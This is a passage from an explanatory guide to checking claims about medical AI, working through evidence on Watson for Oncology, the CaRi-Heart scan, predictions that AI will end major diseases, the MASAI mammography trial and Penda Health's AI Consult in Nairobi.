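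Other figures in the paper are easier to misuse. It reports that 12 devices, or 0.9%, had peer-reviewed publications, but this counts only papers linked to the registered trials, which is why it is so much lower than the 66% in the European survey. The paper also describes the 34 as prospective trials, although its table classifies four of them as retrospective.

The overall rate of 2.5% is low mostly because of radiology, where only 3 of 1,059 devices had a linked trial. In the other specialties, 31 of 298 did, or about 10%, so the overall rate is a poor guide to the chance of finding a trial for a device such as a heart monitor.

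The survey also had no comparison group of devices without AI. Many of those devices, including some hip and knee implants, reach the US market through 510(k) clearance too, so Abulibdeh and colleagues' claim that implantable devices can't be adopted "without proof of clinical impact" is too sweeping.

### Was Watson for Oncology FDA-cleared?

The same paper says that hospitals abroad adopted IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, "after FDA clearance". This appears to be wrong, because IBM sold the program as decision support for doctors, without FDA clearance. The paper's two references for this claim are about how often Watson agreed with doctors, and neither is an FDA record. Every clearance has a number, so anyone who calls a product FDA-cleared should be able to supply it.

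The mistake affects the paper's argument, which uses Watson and the Epic Sepsis Model as examples of AI failing in practice. Epic's model also reached hospitals without FDA clearance, so neither example shows that the FDA cleared a bad product. They are better examples of what can happen when software avoids FDA review.

The paper reports that Watson's advice matched doctors' decisions in 33% of cases in Denmark and in 12% of stomach cancer cases in China. In the Chinese study, agreement was far higher for some other cancers, including ovarian cancer. Agreement is a surrogate endpoint, and a low figure may mean that Watson was wrong, that the doctors were wrong, or that local guidelines favoured different drugs.

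### "No study found" and "no effect"

Finding no outcome study for a product is stronger evidence that none exists when the search is more thorough. Suppose 200 of 1,000 products have an outcome study. A search that finds 90% of these studies will miss 20 and find nothing for 820 products, of which only 2.4% have a study. A search that finds half of the studies will find nothing for 900 products, of which 11% have one.

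Qin and colleagues found that their first search for papers had missed many relevant ones. An AI agent had picked promising papers from 1,415 titles, and their first version included 121 records. A second AI agent then read the titles and abstracts of the 1,280 papers that the first had rejected, and the researchers accepted 110 more. They also ran targeted searches to check their most important claims that no study existed. Two of those claims were wrong, and they corrected them. In their revised paper, they write that evidence was "not identified in the sources searched" and explain that it may still exist.

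Even a perfect search that finds nothing shows only that nobody has published a study, not that the product doesn't work. To say that the product has no worthwhile effect, a checker needs a study precise enough to rule one out, and small trials like the one on bleeding veins rarely are. A confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.03 for the ratio of death rates with and without the product would be good evidence that it has little or no effect on deaths.

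For the fictional sepsis alert, a checker could write: "A search of ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed on 5 December 2026, using the product's current and former names, found no study of deaths." That is easier to defend than "The alert doesn't save lives", and the next person can see where to look again.

### Two assessments of a heart scan

CaRi-Heart, from the Oxford company Caristo Diagnostics, uses CT scans of the heart's arteries to predict a patient's risk of dying from heart disease within eight years. It estimates inflammation from the fat around the arteries and combines that estimate with the amount of plaque and risk factors such as smoking. An independent assessment and a study by a team that included Caristo staff reached very different conclusions about the tool.

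*A cloud-based medical device for predicting cardiac risk* (Westwood, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) is the independent assessment of CaRi-Heart commissioned for NICE. Westwood's team searched 24 databases and found one eligible study. It suggested that CaRi-Heart could predict cardiac deaths, but the team rated it as having a high risk of bias. They found no studies of the device's effect on patients or its costs, and concluded that there weren't enough data for a full cost-effectiveness model. In March 2023 NICE recommended using CaRi-Heart only for research.

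Tsiachristas, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-effectiveness of a novel AI technology to quantify coronary inflammation*, did build a full model, and concluded that CaRi-Heart was highly likely to be cost-effective. Several of the researchers worked for Caristo. Their model linked evidence from different places:

1. **Risk.** They followed 3,393 UK patients for a median of 7.7 years to see how often people in each CaRi-Heart risk group had heart attacks, strokes or other events.
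2. **Treatment.** Doctors wrote down their plans for 744 patients, then saw the CaRi-Heart results. They changed their plans for 45% of the patients, mostly by starting a statin or raising the dose.
3. **Benefit.** A combined analysis of 26 randomised trials supplied the effect of statins. None of those trials used CaRi-Heart to choose patients.
4. **Simulation.** A computer moved 5,000 imaginary patients through three-month steps for 30 years, with and without CaRi-Heart.

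With CaRi-Heart, the simulation produced 129 fewer cardiac deaths (a 12% fall) and 96 fewer heart attacks. Patients gained an average of 0.21 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. At £700 per scan, the extra cost was £693 per patient, or £3,244 per QALY. NICE's usual limit is £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

Timing explains some of the disagreement. Westwood's independent team stopped searching in October 2022, before the main UK study used in the other team's model came out. The teams also asked different questions. Westwood's team looked for studies of how CaRi-Heart affected patients, while the other team calculated what should happen if every step in its model held. The teams weren't entirely separate, since Apostolos Tsiachristas co-wrote both papers.

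NICE's *Review decision* (2025) examined the newer evidence and still found "no direct evidence" that using CaRi-Heart changed patients' outcomes. NICE questioned whether statins would work equally well in the risk groups that CaRi-Heart defines. It also noted that CaRi-Heart seemed to overestimate risk in people with seriously narrowed arteries. After NICE changed its guidelines in 2023, more people were likely to get statins without the scan analysis, so CaRi-Heart would add less.

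The claim about value for money can hold even if the benefit is much smaller than modelled. When Tsiachristas and colleagues halved the effect of statins, the cost rose to only £6,592 per QALY. At £693 per patient, a gain of 0.035 QALYs, about a sixth of the gain in the model, would be enough to meet the limit of £20,000 per QALY. The claim about lives saved depends much more on the size of the benefit. If the benefit were a sixth as large, the number of deaths prevented would fall from 129 to roughly 20.

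NICE recommended CaRi-Heart in December 2026, according to ICT&health's *NHS to deploy AI for earlier detection of heart attack risk* (2026). The recommendation doesn't mean that a study had found fewer deaths among patients who had the analysis. In 2023, NICE's committee said that a study following patients' outcomes would be ideal, but that it would accept linked evidence because such a study might be difficult. The month before the recommendation, Qin and colleagues reported finding no randomised trial with results on clinical outcomes for any type of AI scan analysis they reviewed, including measures of inflammation.

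Several organisations announced this one decision, including the company Caristo Diagnostics in *Caristo Wins NICE Backing to Uncover Hidden Heart Risk Across the UK* (2026) and the charity British Heart Foundation in *AI technology that predicts heart attacks approved for NHS use* (2026). The charity is connected to the product because Charalambos Antoniades, who led the research behind it, is a British Heart Foundation professor.

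*NHS Approves AI That Predicts Heart Attacks a Decade in Advance* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a technology news site, reports that the modelling points to around 7,740 cardiac deaths prevented in England "every year". The simulation predicted 129 fewer cardiac deaths among 5,000 patients over 30 years. The article's figure is exactly 60 times that, so it appears to be the same result scaled up to 300,000 patients. If the NHS analysed 300,000 patients' scans in one year, the model would predict 7,740 fewer cardiac deaths over the next 30 years, an average of 258 a year. The yearly total could approach 7,740 only after the NHS had analysed 300,000 new patients every year for decades.

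The NHS is also unlikely to start at that scale. The budget estimates in NICE's review are based on 2% of eligible patients getting the analysis in the first year and 20% in the fifth, when it would cost about £30 million. At £700 each, that pays for about 43,000 patients. Even if the model is otherwise right, that would mean about 1,100 fewer cardiac deaths over those patients' lifetimes.

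## Assessing predictions that AI will cure diseases

Before the results exist, a checker can ask what would count as success, by what date and on what conditions. A prediction with no date or no definition of success can never be shown to be wrong. The checker can also ask which steps have to happen first and how the speaker's earlier predictions turned out.

### "Relics of the past"

On 10 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic began marketing its shares to investors with a video. In it, chief executive Dario Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Constantin, 2026, *Doctors push back on Amodei’s claim AI will end cancer*). He added that "if we do this right", humanity could create "an age of miracles".

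A post on X with more than two million views said Amodei had predicted that the four diseases "will be cured", but he didn't use the word "cured" in that sentence. A disease can become a relic without a cure, as smallpox did through vaccination. But "relics" is a harder goal than "cured" in another way, because a disease stays common if few people can get the cure.

The prediction was also part of a case for Anthropic. In the next sentence, transcribed in Reece's *Disease relics* (2026), Amodei says that the company that "gets the risks right" will be the one society trusts to build the benefits. Fortune reported that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pitches Healthcare AI as Answer to Public Skepticism*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in August the company was telling prospective investors that its health and biology work would improve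 public opinion of AI.

Amodei also has a personal reason to care how quickly treatments improve. Fortune (2025) reports that his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% three or four years later. In an August 2026 post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Amodei wrote that saying AI will cure cancer is "more a cliche than it is inspiring", that most people think it is deceptive, and that AI companies hadn't yet delivered on their big promises.

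### The essay behind the prediction

In October 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, set out a longer version with different goals for each disease.

| Disease | Goal in the 2024 essay | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Eliminate most of it, with cuts of 95% or more in deaths and new cases "possible" | Some rare, difficult cancers may persist |
| Alzheimer's | Prevent it | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
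| Heart disease | Improve treatment | None specific to heart disease |
| Mental illness | Cure most of it, "probably" | Conditions rooted in the brain's structure may be harder |

The essay's timeline also depends on when "powerful AI" arrives. Amodei defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He thought it could exist as early as 2026, and guessed that biologists would make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in the 5 to 10 years after that. He said his list of results wasn't based on any rigorous method and would almost certainly be wrong in its details.

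Amodei's dates have stayed consistent. The essay says that everything on the list could happen in 7 to 12 years if powerful AI arrives early, or between October 2031 and October 2036. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026), a Chinese news report. That again gives 2031 to 2036, and the video's "less than a decade" ends in November 2036. But the sentence in the video omits the condition that powerful AI arrives early. If it arrived at the end of 2028, the essay's window would run from the end of 2033 to the end of 2038, so the essay's prediction could come true after the video's deadline had passed.

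The essay's figures for cancer can also be checked against each other. Amodei writes that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, the share of today's death rate left after *n* years is 0.98ⁿ:

- After 10 years it is 82%, a fall of 18%.
- After 50 years it is 36%, a fall of 64%.
- After 100 years it is 13%, a fall of 87%.

Making 50 to 100 years of such progress in a decade would therefore cut cancer deaths by 64% to 87%. That would be one of the greatest achievements in medical history, but it falls short of 95%, and it would still leave roughly 80,000 to 220,000 cancer deaths a year in the US.

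### Other predictions and their record

According to Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease*, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI division, has spoken of a possible "end of disease", with cures for all illnesses within the next decade. His prediction covers every disease, so it is even harder to fulfil than Amodei's, though he presents it as a possibility. He has a commercial interest too, as he also runs Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs with AI.

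Fortune's *The U.S. just bet $1 billion* (2025) reports a narrower forecast, tied to a US government investment in AI supercomputers, that most cancers can become "manageable conditions" within eight years, or by October 2033. That would be easier to achieve than elimination, and a checker could score it with survival rates if someone first defined "manageable". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted significant progress in biology and health over the next 12 to 18 months, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). His deadline is near, but almost any new drug could count as "significant".

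At least one earlier goal of this kind has failed. In 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, then director of the US National Cancer Institute, set a goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015, but cancer killed almost 600,000 Americans that year. In Biohub's *Building Tools to Accelerate Science with Medscape’s Dr. Eric Topol*, Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical AI, recalls reading in *The Economist* in 1994 that all serious diseases would be cured by 2050, a date that is still far off. Von Eschenbach didn't have today's AI, so his missed goal is a reason to be cautious about current predictions but doesn't refute them.

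None of Amodei's predictions about disease has reached its deadline, but one of his predictions about software has. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he said this was true at Anthropic and some of its customers, but not of the software industry as a whole. Whether he was right depends on whose code he meant, which he hadn't specified.

### What the critics said

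David Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, replied that the outcome would be amazing but was "not likely". *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces his post. His reasons were that much of biology is still unknown and that getting proof from randomised trials in people is the slowest part of the work. He expects AI to bring steady, incremental progress.

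Replying to the post that said "cured", Topol called curing all these diseases in ten years "impossible", though he described himself as very optimistic about AI in health. According to Constantin, Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, also used the word "impossible" about curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness.

"Impossible" is also a prediction, and a stronger one than "not likely". Topol's use is the safer of the two, because he would be right if even one of the four diseases remained.

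Critics have interests too. Eli Lilly, which sells drugs for Alzheimer's and obesity, has spent decades learning to run trials and may not welcome predictions that software firms will soon transform the business. But faster drug discovery would also make Lilly money, so it isn't clear whether its interests favour doubting these predictions or endorsing them. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, dismissed such timelines as "complete BS". Shrivastav reports that Vertex evaluated about 50 AI firms by having them analyse 10,000 compounds, and that none produced a viable drug on its own. This is evidence about those firms, but Amodei is predicting what much more capable systems will do.

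Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, compares Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes of Theranos. But Amodei was talking about the future, while Holmes misled investors about what her machines could already do, which someone with access to them could have tested at the time.

### How long a new drug takes

*Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown et al., 2022) puts the typical time from a drug's first trial in people to its approval at about eight years. Suppose it then takes two more years for most patients to get the drug and for deaths to fall. To meet a deadline of November 2036, the first volunteer would have had to take the drug by November 2026, the month the video came out. If AI halved the eight years, the latest starting date would be November 2030. Amodei thinks a very effective drug could go from first trial to approval in about a year, which would make the latest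 starting date November 2033.

Most drugs that enter trials also fail. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2019) found that 13.8% of drug programmes that started human trials led to approval. For cancer, the figure was 3.4%. Cummings and colleagues (2014) found a 99.6% failure rate for Alzheimer's drugs between 2002 and 2012, although regulators have approved new ones since.

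AI could help by supplying many more candidate drugs. If each has a chance *s* of approval, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success among *n* is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. If *s* is 3.4%, 87 cancer drugs would give a 95% chance of at least one approval, and 1,000 would produce about 34. If enough patients volunteered, all the drugs could go through trials at once, which might take no longer than testing one. But drugs based on the same mistaken theory tend to fail together, and an approved cancer drug often adds only months of life.

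Rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine developed using generative AI, is a useful test case. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company says it took about 18 months to go from a biological target to a drug candidate, a stage that often takes several years. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, the volume of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 ml on the highest dose and fell by 20 ml on placebo. This volume is a surrogate endpoint, and the trial was too short and small to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

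Insilico gave the first patient in its Phase 3 trial of rentosertib a dose on 9 September 2026. According to the company's announcement, the lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if things go well. Approval in 2029 or 2030 would come about eight years after the first volunteers took the drug, around the start of 2022, which is close to the typical time. So far, AI seems to have saved time before the human trials but little during them. In Wong, Siah and Lo's data, about 59% of programmes that reached Phase 3 were approved, so rentosertib could still fail.

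| Step | What AI could speed up | What sets the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a drug | Ideas, designs and the choice of experiments | How fast cells and animals grow |
| Setting up a trial | Finding suitable patients and drafting documents | Hospital capacity and patients' willingness |
| Treating and following patients | Detecting early signs of benefit | How long the disease takes to progress |
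| Review by regulators | Writing reports, which Anthropic says it can cut "from months to minutes" | Safety questions and factory inspections |
| Reaching patients | Diagnosis and planning | Manufacturing, price and access to doctors |

### The case for a faster timeline

AI has already sped up parts of biology. Shrivastav reports that AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and Amodei calls its success a proof of principle, though in a narrow field. In November 2026, OpenAI reported lab tests of proteins designed with its general-purpose models, in which about 11% of the proteins bound to their targets. Knowing a protein's structure and designing a protein that binds to a target are both early steps towards a drug.

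Amodei accepts that experiments and trials limit the speed, and his reply to critics like Ricks is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Statistics supports him. A trial that compares two equal groups needs roughly this many events, such as deaths or new diagnoses, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

events = 31.4 ÷ [ln(*HR*)]²

*HR* is the hazard ratio, the rate of events with the drug divided by the rate without it. A trial needs about 630 events to detect the effect of a drug that cuts the rate by 20% (*HR* = 0.8), but only about 65 for a drug that halves it. If 40 events a year occur in a trial of 2,000 people, the trial would take almost 16 years for the first drug and about 20 months for the second.

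The COVID-19 vaccines show how fast clinical testing can go. They reached the public about nine months after human trials began, partly because the vaccines had large effects, the trials enrolled tens of thousands of volunteers, and the virus was spreading widely.

Trials of drugs to prevent Alzheimer's are much harder to speed up, because the disease develops over many years before symptoms appear. In the A4 study, researchers gave Lilly's drug solanezumab or a placebo to people who had early signs of the disease in their brains but could still think normally. After about four and a half years, the drug hadn't slowed their decline. Enrolling ten times as many volunteers wouldn't have let the researchers learn in six months what a drug does after four years.

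Regulators could shorten such trials by accepting a surrogate, such as a blood test that reliably predicts dementia. Amodei also hopes that AI will build better cell and animal models, or simulations, so that fewer drugs fail in human trials. Both approaches are plausible, but validating the surrogate or model can take years of follow-up. His timeline is most believable for diseases in which a very effective drug would show its benefit within months, and least believable for preventing Alzheimer's.

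### A version that could be scored

A prediction needs a probability to be scored, because "I think" could mean 55% or 95%. Forecasters often use the **Brier score**, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a 90% prediction scores 0.81 and a 10% prediction scores 0.01. A critic who says "impossible" is in effect predicting 0%, which gets the best possible score, 0, if the event doesn't happen and the worst, 1, if it does.

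Each of the four diseases should have its own probability. If each had a 70% chance of becoming a relic and the chances were independent, the chance of all four becoming relics would be 24%. The chances aren't fully independent, since the same AI would help with all four diseases, so the combined chance would be between 24% and 70%.

A threshold of 90% is a reasonable reading of "relics", between the 87% that Amodei's pace of progress implies for cancer and the 95% he called possible. US figures are convenient because government agencies collect them every year, and adjusting them for age stops an ageing population from hiding progress. An earlier checkpoint would also help, so that nobody has to wait ten years to learn anything. Amodei would need to agree to these choices and fill in the blanks:

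The main prediction is that in 2036, each of these age-adjusted US rates will be at least 90% below its 2025 level: deaths from cancer (probability __%), new diagnoses of Alzheimer's (__%), deaths from heart disease (__%) and adults with a serious mental illness (__%). The checkpoint is that by the end of 2030, a randomised trial for each disease will have shown that a new treatment developed with AI at least halves deaths, new cases or the number of people who remain ill (__% for each disease). The conditional version is that if a panel named in advance agrees by the end of 2028 that powerful AI, as the 2024 essay defines it, exists, the four rates will reach the same targets within ten years of the panel's decision (__% for each); otherwise, this version is void.

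## Three claims checked from start to finish

A check should end in a verdict that a reader can understand without repeating the work. The table lists five possible verdicts, each with an example sentence about the fictional sepsis alert.

| Verdict | When it applies | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Evidence that outsiders can inspect shows what the claim says, for the same product, patients and outcome | "A randomised trial in 40 hospitals found fewer deaths with the version of the alert now on sale." |
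| Supported for a narrower claim | The evidence is sound but covers a different outcome, fewer patients or a smaller effect | "Patients got antibiotics 40 minutes sooner with the alert, but no study has shown that fewer of them died." |
| Unsourced | The speaker gives no study, dataset or method that an outsider can inspect | "The company had not supplied a source for the 20% by 5 December 2026, so the claim is unproven." |
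| Contradicted | Good evidence rules the claim out, or the speaker's own source gives a different result | "The company's records show a fall from 15% to 14%, which is 7%, not 20%." |
| Not yet testable | The events that would settle the claim haven't happened | "The company expects sepsis deaths to be rare by 2036, and nobody can score that yet." |

A study that is too weak to support a claim often supports a narrower one. One announcement can contain several claims that deserve different verdicts. Each verdict applies to the claim's exact wording and holds only as of its date, because a new trial can change it.

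### AI that reads mammograms

ScreenPoint Medical, a Dutch company, sells Transpara, a program that looks for signs of breast cancer in mammograms. ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026) announced that the program had "contributed to a 12% reduction in the rate of interval cancers". Interval cancers are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of the last one. The company also said Transpara increased cancer detection by 29% and reduced the screen-reading workload by 44%.

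All three figures come from one randomised trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), and the company names the journal papers, so the claims are easy to trace.

ScreenPoint gains if people believe them. According to AuntMinnie's *ScreenPoint Medical raises $16M for breast AI expansion*, the company cited MASAI when it announced new funding, most of it from two existing investors, Insight Partners and Siemens Healthineers. The trial had Swedish charity and government funding. Kristina Lång, its lead researcher, discloses that she has been on an advisory board for Siemens Healthineers. Readers should know about this link to an investor in the product's maker, but it is weaker than being paid by the maker.

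Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the trial worked:

1. A computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites to one of two groups after their mammograms.
2. In the AI group, Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total.
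3. The radiologists first read the images without the AI's marks, then switched on the marks for higher-risk images to see which areas it found suspicious.
4. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, as is standard in Europe.

In both groups, the radiologists decided which women to call back for more tests. They could overrule the AI and often did. The AI flagged about 1% of mammograms as extra-high risk, and the radiologists called back only 39% of those women.

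| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The 29% figure is correct. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 9% to 51%. That is roughly one extra cancer found for every 700 women screened, with almost no increase in false alarms.

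The 44% is also correct as a count of readings, but it doesn't measure how many hours the radiologists saved, because some readings take longer than others. It also depends on how many radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the US, usually only one does, so there is no second reading for the AI to replace.

Finding more cancers is useful only if earlier treatment helps the women who have them. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring. But of the 53 extra invasive cancers in the AI group, 33 were grade I, the grade that tends to grow most slowly. Early treatment may have helped those women, or some of them may not have needed it.

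Interval cancers are a better indicator, because a programme that catches dangerous cancers earlier should leave fewer to appear between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, which is where the company's 12% comes from. The confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

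MASAI was a **non-inferiority trial**, which tries to rule out that a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin was 20%, and the upper limit of 18% is below it, so the trial succeeded. It showed that replacing most second readings with AI didn't increase interval cancers by as much as 20%, but not that AI reduced them.

ScreenPoint Medical also reported 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types. There were 43 of these in the AI group and 59 in the control group, a ratio of 0.73. A rough confidence interval for the ratio of two small counts comes from multiplying and dividing it by

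exp[1.96 × √(1/43 + 1/59)] = 1.48

That gives a range from 0.49 to 1.08, so chance could explain this difference too. Gommers and colleagues present the counts only as a description.

The evidence is stronger for the trial's sensitivity result. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise just because screening finds more cancers. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If there had been 93 in both groups, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been 78.4% (338 ÷ (338 + 93)). If some of the extra cancers were harmless, finding them raised sensitivity without helping anyone.

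Nobody has measured whether AI-supported screening reduces deaths from breast cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, notes that none of MASAI's three analyses had breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis as an endpoint.

Screening in Denmark and Germany also detected more cancers with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that cancers found per 1,000 screenings rose from 7.0 to 8.2 in Denmark after AI came into use. In a German study of 463,094 women, the rate was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study randomised women, so MASAI remains the best evidence, but they make it less likely that MASAI's result was specific to its four Swedish sites.

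The verdicts are:

- **More cancers found with fewer readings: supported**, for programmes in which two radiologists would otherwise read each mammogram.
- **A 12% reduction in interval cancers: supported for a narrower claim.** A fair wording would be: "Interval cancers were no more than 18% more common with AI, and may have been less common."

ScreenPoint's chief executive, Pieter Kroese, went further and said that breast AI "is having a profound impact for women around the world". If he meant that women live longer or suffer less, MASAI doesn't support the claim.

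### An AI assistant in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda built AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check the medical record as the clinician fills it in. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers advice, and a red pop-up warns of a serious problem. The clinician has to acknowledge the red warning but can ignore its advice.

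OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (July 2025) announced that AI Consult had "substantially reduced diagnostic and treatment errors" in a study of 39,849 visits. This is a process claim, and OpenAI didn't say patients got better faster.

The study is *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI paid for it and took part in the analysis and reporting. Ten of the 18 authors worked for Penda, seven for OpenAI and one for Nairobi County. The study is therefore not independent, and its methods deserve a close reading.

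Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The main results cover 1 March onward, after staff had a month to get used to the tool. A group of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, then looked for errors in the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. OpenAI selected them, but the doctors didn't know which clinicians had used AI or even that the study was about AI.

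The headline total of 39,849 visits is 270 too high. Korom and colleagues list 20,589 visits with AI and 18,990 without, which makes 39,579. OpenAI gives the first figure as 20,859, with two digits swapped. The difference doesn't matter to the result. It matters more that the error rates come from at most 5,666 visits, not nearly 40,000.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI | 95% confidence interval | Visits per error avoided |
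|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

Readers can work out the underlying error rates from the last column. One treatment error avoided in every 13.9 visits is an absolute reduction of 7.2 percentage points. If that is 12.7% of the starting rate, the rate fell from about 57% to about 49%. By the same method, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%. AI Consult made a real difference by this measure, but the reviewers still found treatment errors in about half of the visits where clinicians had the tool.

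The reviewers often disagreed. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the reviewers didn't know who had used AI, their disagreement would usually make a real effect look smaller and wouldn't create a false one.

A more serious problem is that the reviewers saw only the written record. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes had a median of 600 characters, compared with 490 without AI. A clinician who asked about a child's fever but didn't write down the answer could appear to have made an error. Some of the improvement may therefore be in record-keeping, especially for history-taking, where errors fell most. That explanation is weaker for prescriptions, which are recorded either way, and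 reviewers found fewer wrong medicines in the AI group.

Penda also worked hard to get clinicians to use the tool. Managers coached them and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. In the first month, before this effort began, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI, a difference that chance could explain. Another clinic that just installs the software might see less benefit. Visits also took longer with AI, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

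Penda's staff phoned patients eight days after their visits, and fewer than 40% responded. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI reported this result in its announcement and said a randomised trial was under way to measure the effect on patients.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues have now published that trial as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. Three of the researchers had also worked on the first study, and two of those three hold stock options in Penda. The trial is therefore not fully independent, but it is much more independent than the first study.

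The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family doctors judged which cases counted as failures without knowing which group each patient was in.

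Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without (2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions for an ordinary reason, which the following invented example with two clinics illustrates.

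| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

In this example, AI does better in each clinic but worse overall because most of the patients treated with AI came from the clinic with sicker people. The real trial had similar imbalances. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without, and another contributed 90 with AI and 585 without. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, though it doesn't settle whether AI helped. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one added.

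The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers had designed it to detect a drop in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. An analysis done for them suggested that detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as deaths, would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

The trial may also have tested AI Consult under less favourable conditions, because it added no incentives to use the tool. In a sample of 1,000 red warnings, clinicians fully followed only 19.5%, although the expert panel considered about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. The trial also began four days after the first study ended, in the same group of clinics. If some clinicians in the control group had learned from weeks of using AI Consult in that study, the gap between the groups would have narrowed.

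The two studies agree on the quality of records. The Kenyan panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with AI as without it. But the trial found no clear improvement in specific decisions, such as whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotics or whether clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than OpenAI's: clinicians who had AI Consult, and coaching in how to use it, had fewer diagnostic and treatment errors in their records. Neither study provides evidence that AI makes patients in Nairobi healthier.

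### AI that writes doctors' notes

AI note-takers, often called ambient scribes, are also marketed as producing better notes. They listen to a conversation between doctor and patient and draft the note for the doctor to check. Companies and hospitals say that this improves care, which could mean that doctors have an easier day, patients get more attention, or patients end up healthier.

When Microsoft announced its Dragon Copilot assistant in March 2025, it said users of its existing technology reported saving five minutes per visit. It also said 70% of clinicians reported "reduced feelings of burnout and fatigue" and 93% of patients reported "a better overall experience". These figures come from surveys of people already using the product, with no control group.

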